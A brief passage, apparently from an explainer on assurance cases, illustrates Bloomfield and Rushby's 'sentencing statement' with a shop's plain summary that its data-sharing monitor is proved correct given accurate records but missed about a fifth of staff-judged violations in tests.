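Few customers will read the full statement. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend giving users a "sentencing statement", a brief summary of an assurance case. The shop's could be: "We have proved that our monitor enforces our data-sharing rule on every message it checks, as long as its records are right. In tests, the rule missed about a fifth of the conversations that our staff considered violations."
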